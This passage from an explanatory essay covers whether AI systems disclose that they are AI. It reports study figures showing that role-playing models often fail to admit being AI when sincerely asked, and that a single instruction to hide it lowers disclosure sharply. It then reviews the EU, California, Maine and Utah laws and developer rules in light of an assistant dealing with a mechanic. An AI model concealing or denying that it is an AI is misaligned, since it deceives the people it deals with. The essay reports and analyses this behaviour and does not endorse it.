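In one set of tests, models often admitted to being AI under ordinary instructions, did so much less when playing a role, and almost never did so when told to hide it. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), an audit of 19,200 responses from 16 models with downloadable weights, also found that models that readily acknowledged being AI under neutral instructions did so much less often when given a human professional's background. Models that reliably disclosed being AI in one profession did not necessarily do so in another.

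*RealityTest* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, used questions from real people. The researchers showed 784 people from 49 countries an ambiguous conversation and asked what they would write or say next to find out whether the other side was human. Only 31 per cent asked directly, 37 per cent didn't really probe, and others asked about the partner's life, set it a task or tried to trick it. People asked directly least often in settings such as dating and scams, perhaps because the question would insult a real match.

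The researchers then asked the direct questions of models that had been given a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, but no instructions about disclosure. The 17 text models disclosed that they were AI between 8 and 92 per cent of the time, and the six speech models between 10 and 57 per cent. Models from the same company could differ greatly. GPT-4o disclosed it 13 per cent of the time and GPT-5.1 86 per cent. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the model did, and a single instruction to hide the truth brought even the models that disclosed most often below 30 per cent. All of the companies have since released newer models.

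On these figures, a right to ask achieves little by itself. If 31 per cent of people ask directly and the model discloses that it is an AI 92 per cent of the time, about 29 per cent find out by asking. With the model that disclosed least often, the figure is between 2 and 3 per cent. The researchers had told these people to find out, whereas a busy mechanic may never wonder. A mechanic who does might ask "Is that Sam?", which may not count as a question about being an AI under Gausen and colleagues' definition.

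### Laws and developers' rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts the duty to disclose on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. They must design systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people are clearly told, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The Act sets 2 August 2026 as the starting date. It exempts cases where a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI, and some systems used to investigate crime.

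The garage case is less clear. A shop's chatbot plainly interacts with customers, but Sam's assistant is built to talk to Sam, and a developer could argue that the mechanic only receives its messages. If Sam copies the assistant's draft into an email, a person has sent it. The exception for obvious cases is also hard to apply, because a frequent chatbot user may find it obvious that a message came from an AI when the mechanic does not. The Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on how Article 50 works in practice, but these cannot change the article, so hard cases will end up in court.

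California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to interact with someone in California online with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that they are using a bot is not liable. A bot that passes as human but describes a product truthfully may therefore be legal. The law covers automated online accounts, so it probably wouldn't apply to phone calls like those Google demonstrated with Duplex.

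Newer state laws drop the requirement of intent but cover only particular relationships. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbots to carry a notice if a reasonable person would take them for human. Maine's 2025 law forbids businesses to use a chatbot that a reasonable consumer could mistake for a human unless they give clear notice. In Utah, a business generally has to disclose generative AI in a consumer transaction only if the customer clearly asks, and most people in *RealityTest* didn't ask. Members of licensed professions in Utah must disclose it without being asked in high-risk cases, such as those involving medical or financial advice.

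The laws in Maine and Utah protect customers from businesses. In the brake example, the customer is the one using an AI and the business doesn't know it, so neither law helps the mechanic.

Developers' own rules have a similar gap. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, describes honesty mainly as a duty to the user. By default, a model shouldn't mislead the user through false statements or important omissions. This protects Sam as the user of a chatbot that the garage runs on an OpenAI model. But Sam is also the user when Sam's own assistant runs on that model and deals with the mechanic, so it is less certain how much candour the mechanic can expect.

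Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, goes further on both points. Claude may use another name and personality if a business wants, but it shouldn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It should also be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, without representing that side's interests. The honesty requirement would rule out inventing a rival quote, but the constitution doesn't clearly require Claude to introduce itself as an AI in the first message to a garage.

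A written rule does not guarantee the behaviour either. In *RealityTest*, Claude Opus 4.6 admitted to being an AI in 66 per cent of cases when asked directly, although the constitution allows no exception for a customer service role. Except perhaps for Article 50, none of these rules plainly requires Sam's assistant to open by identifying itself as an AI. None requires it to add whom it represents and what it may agree to.
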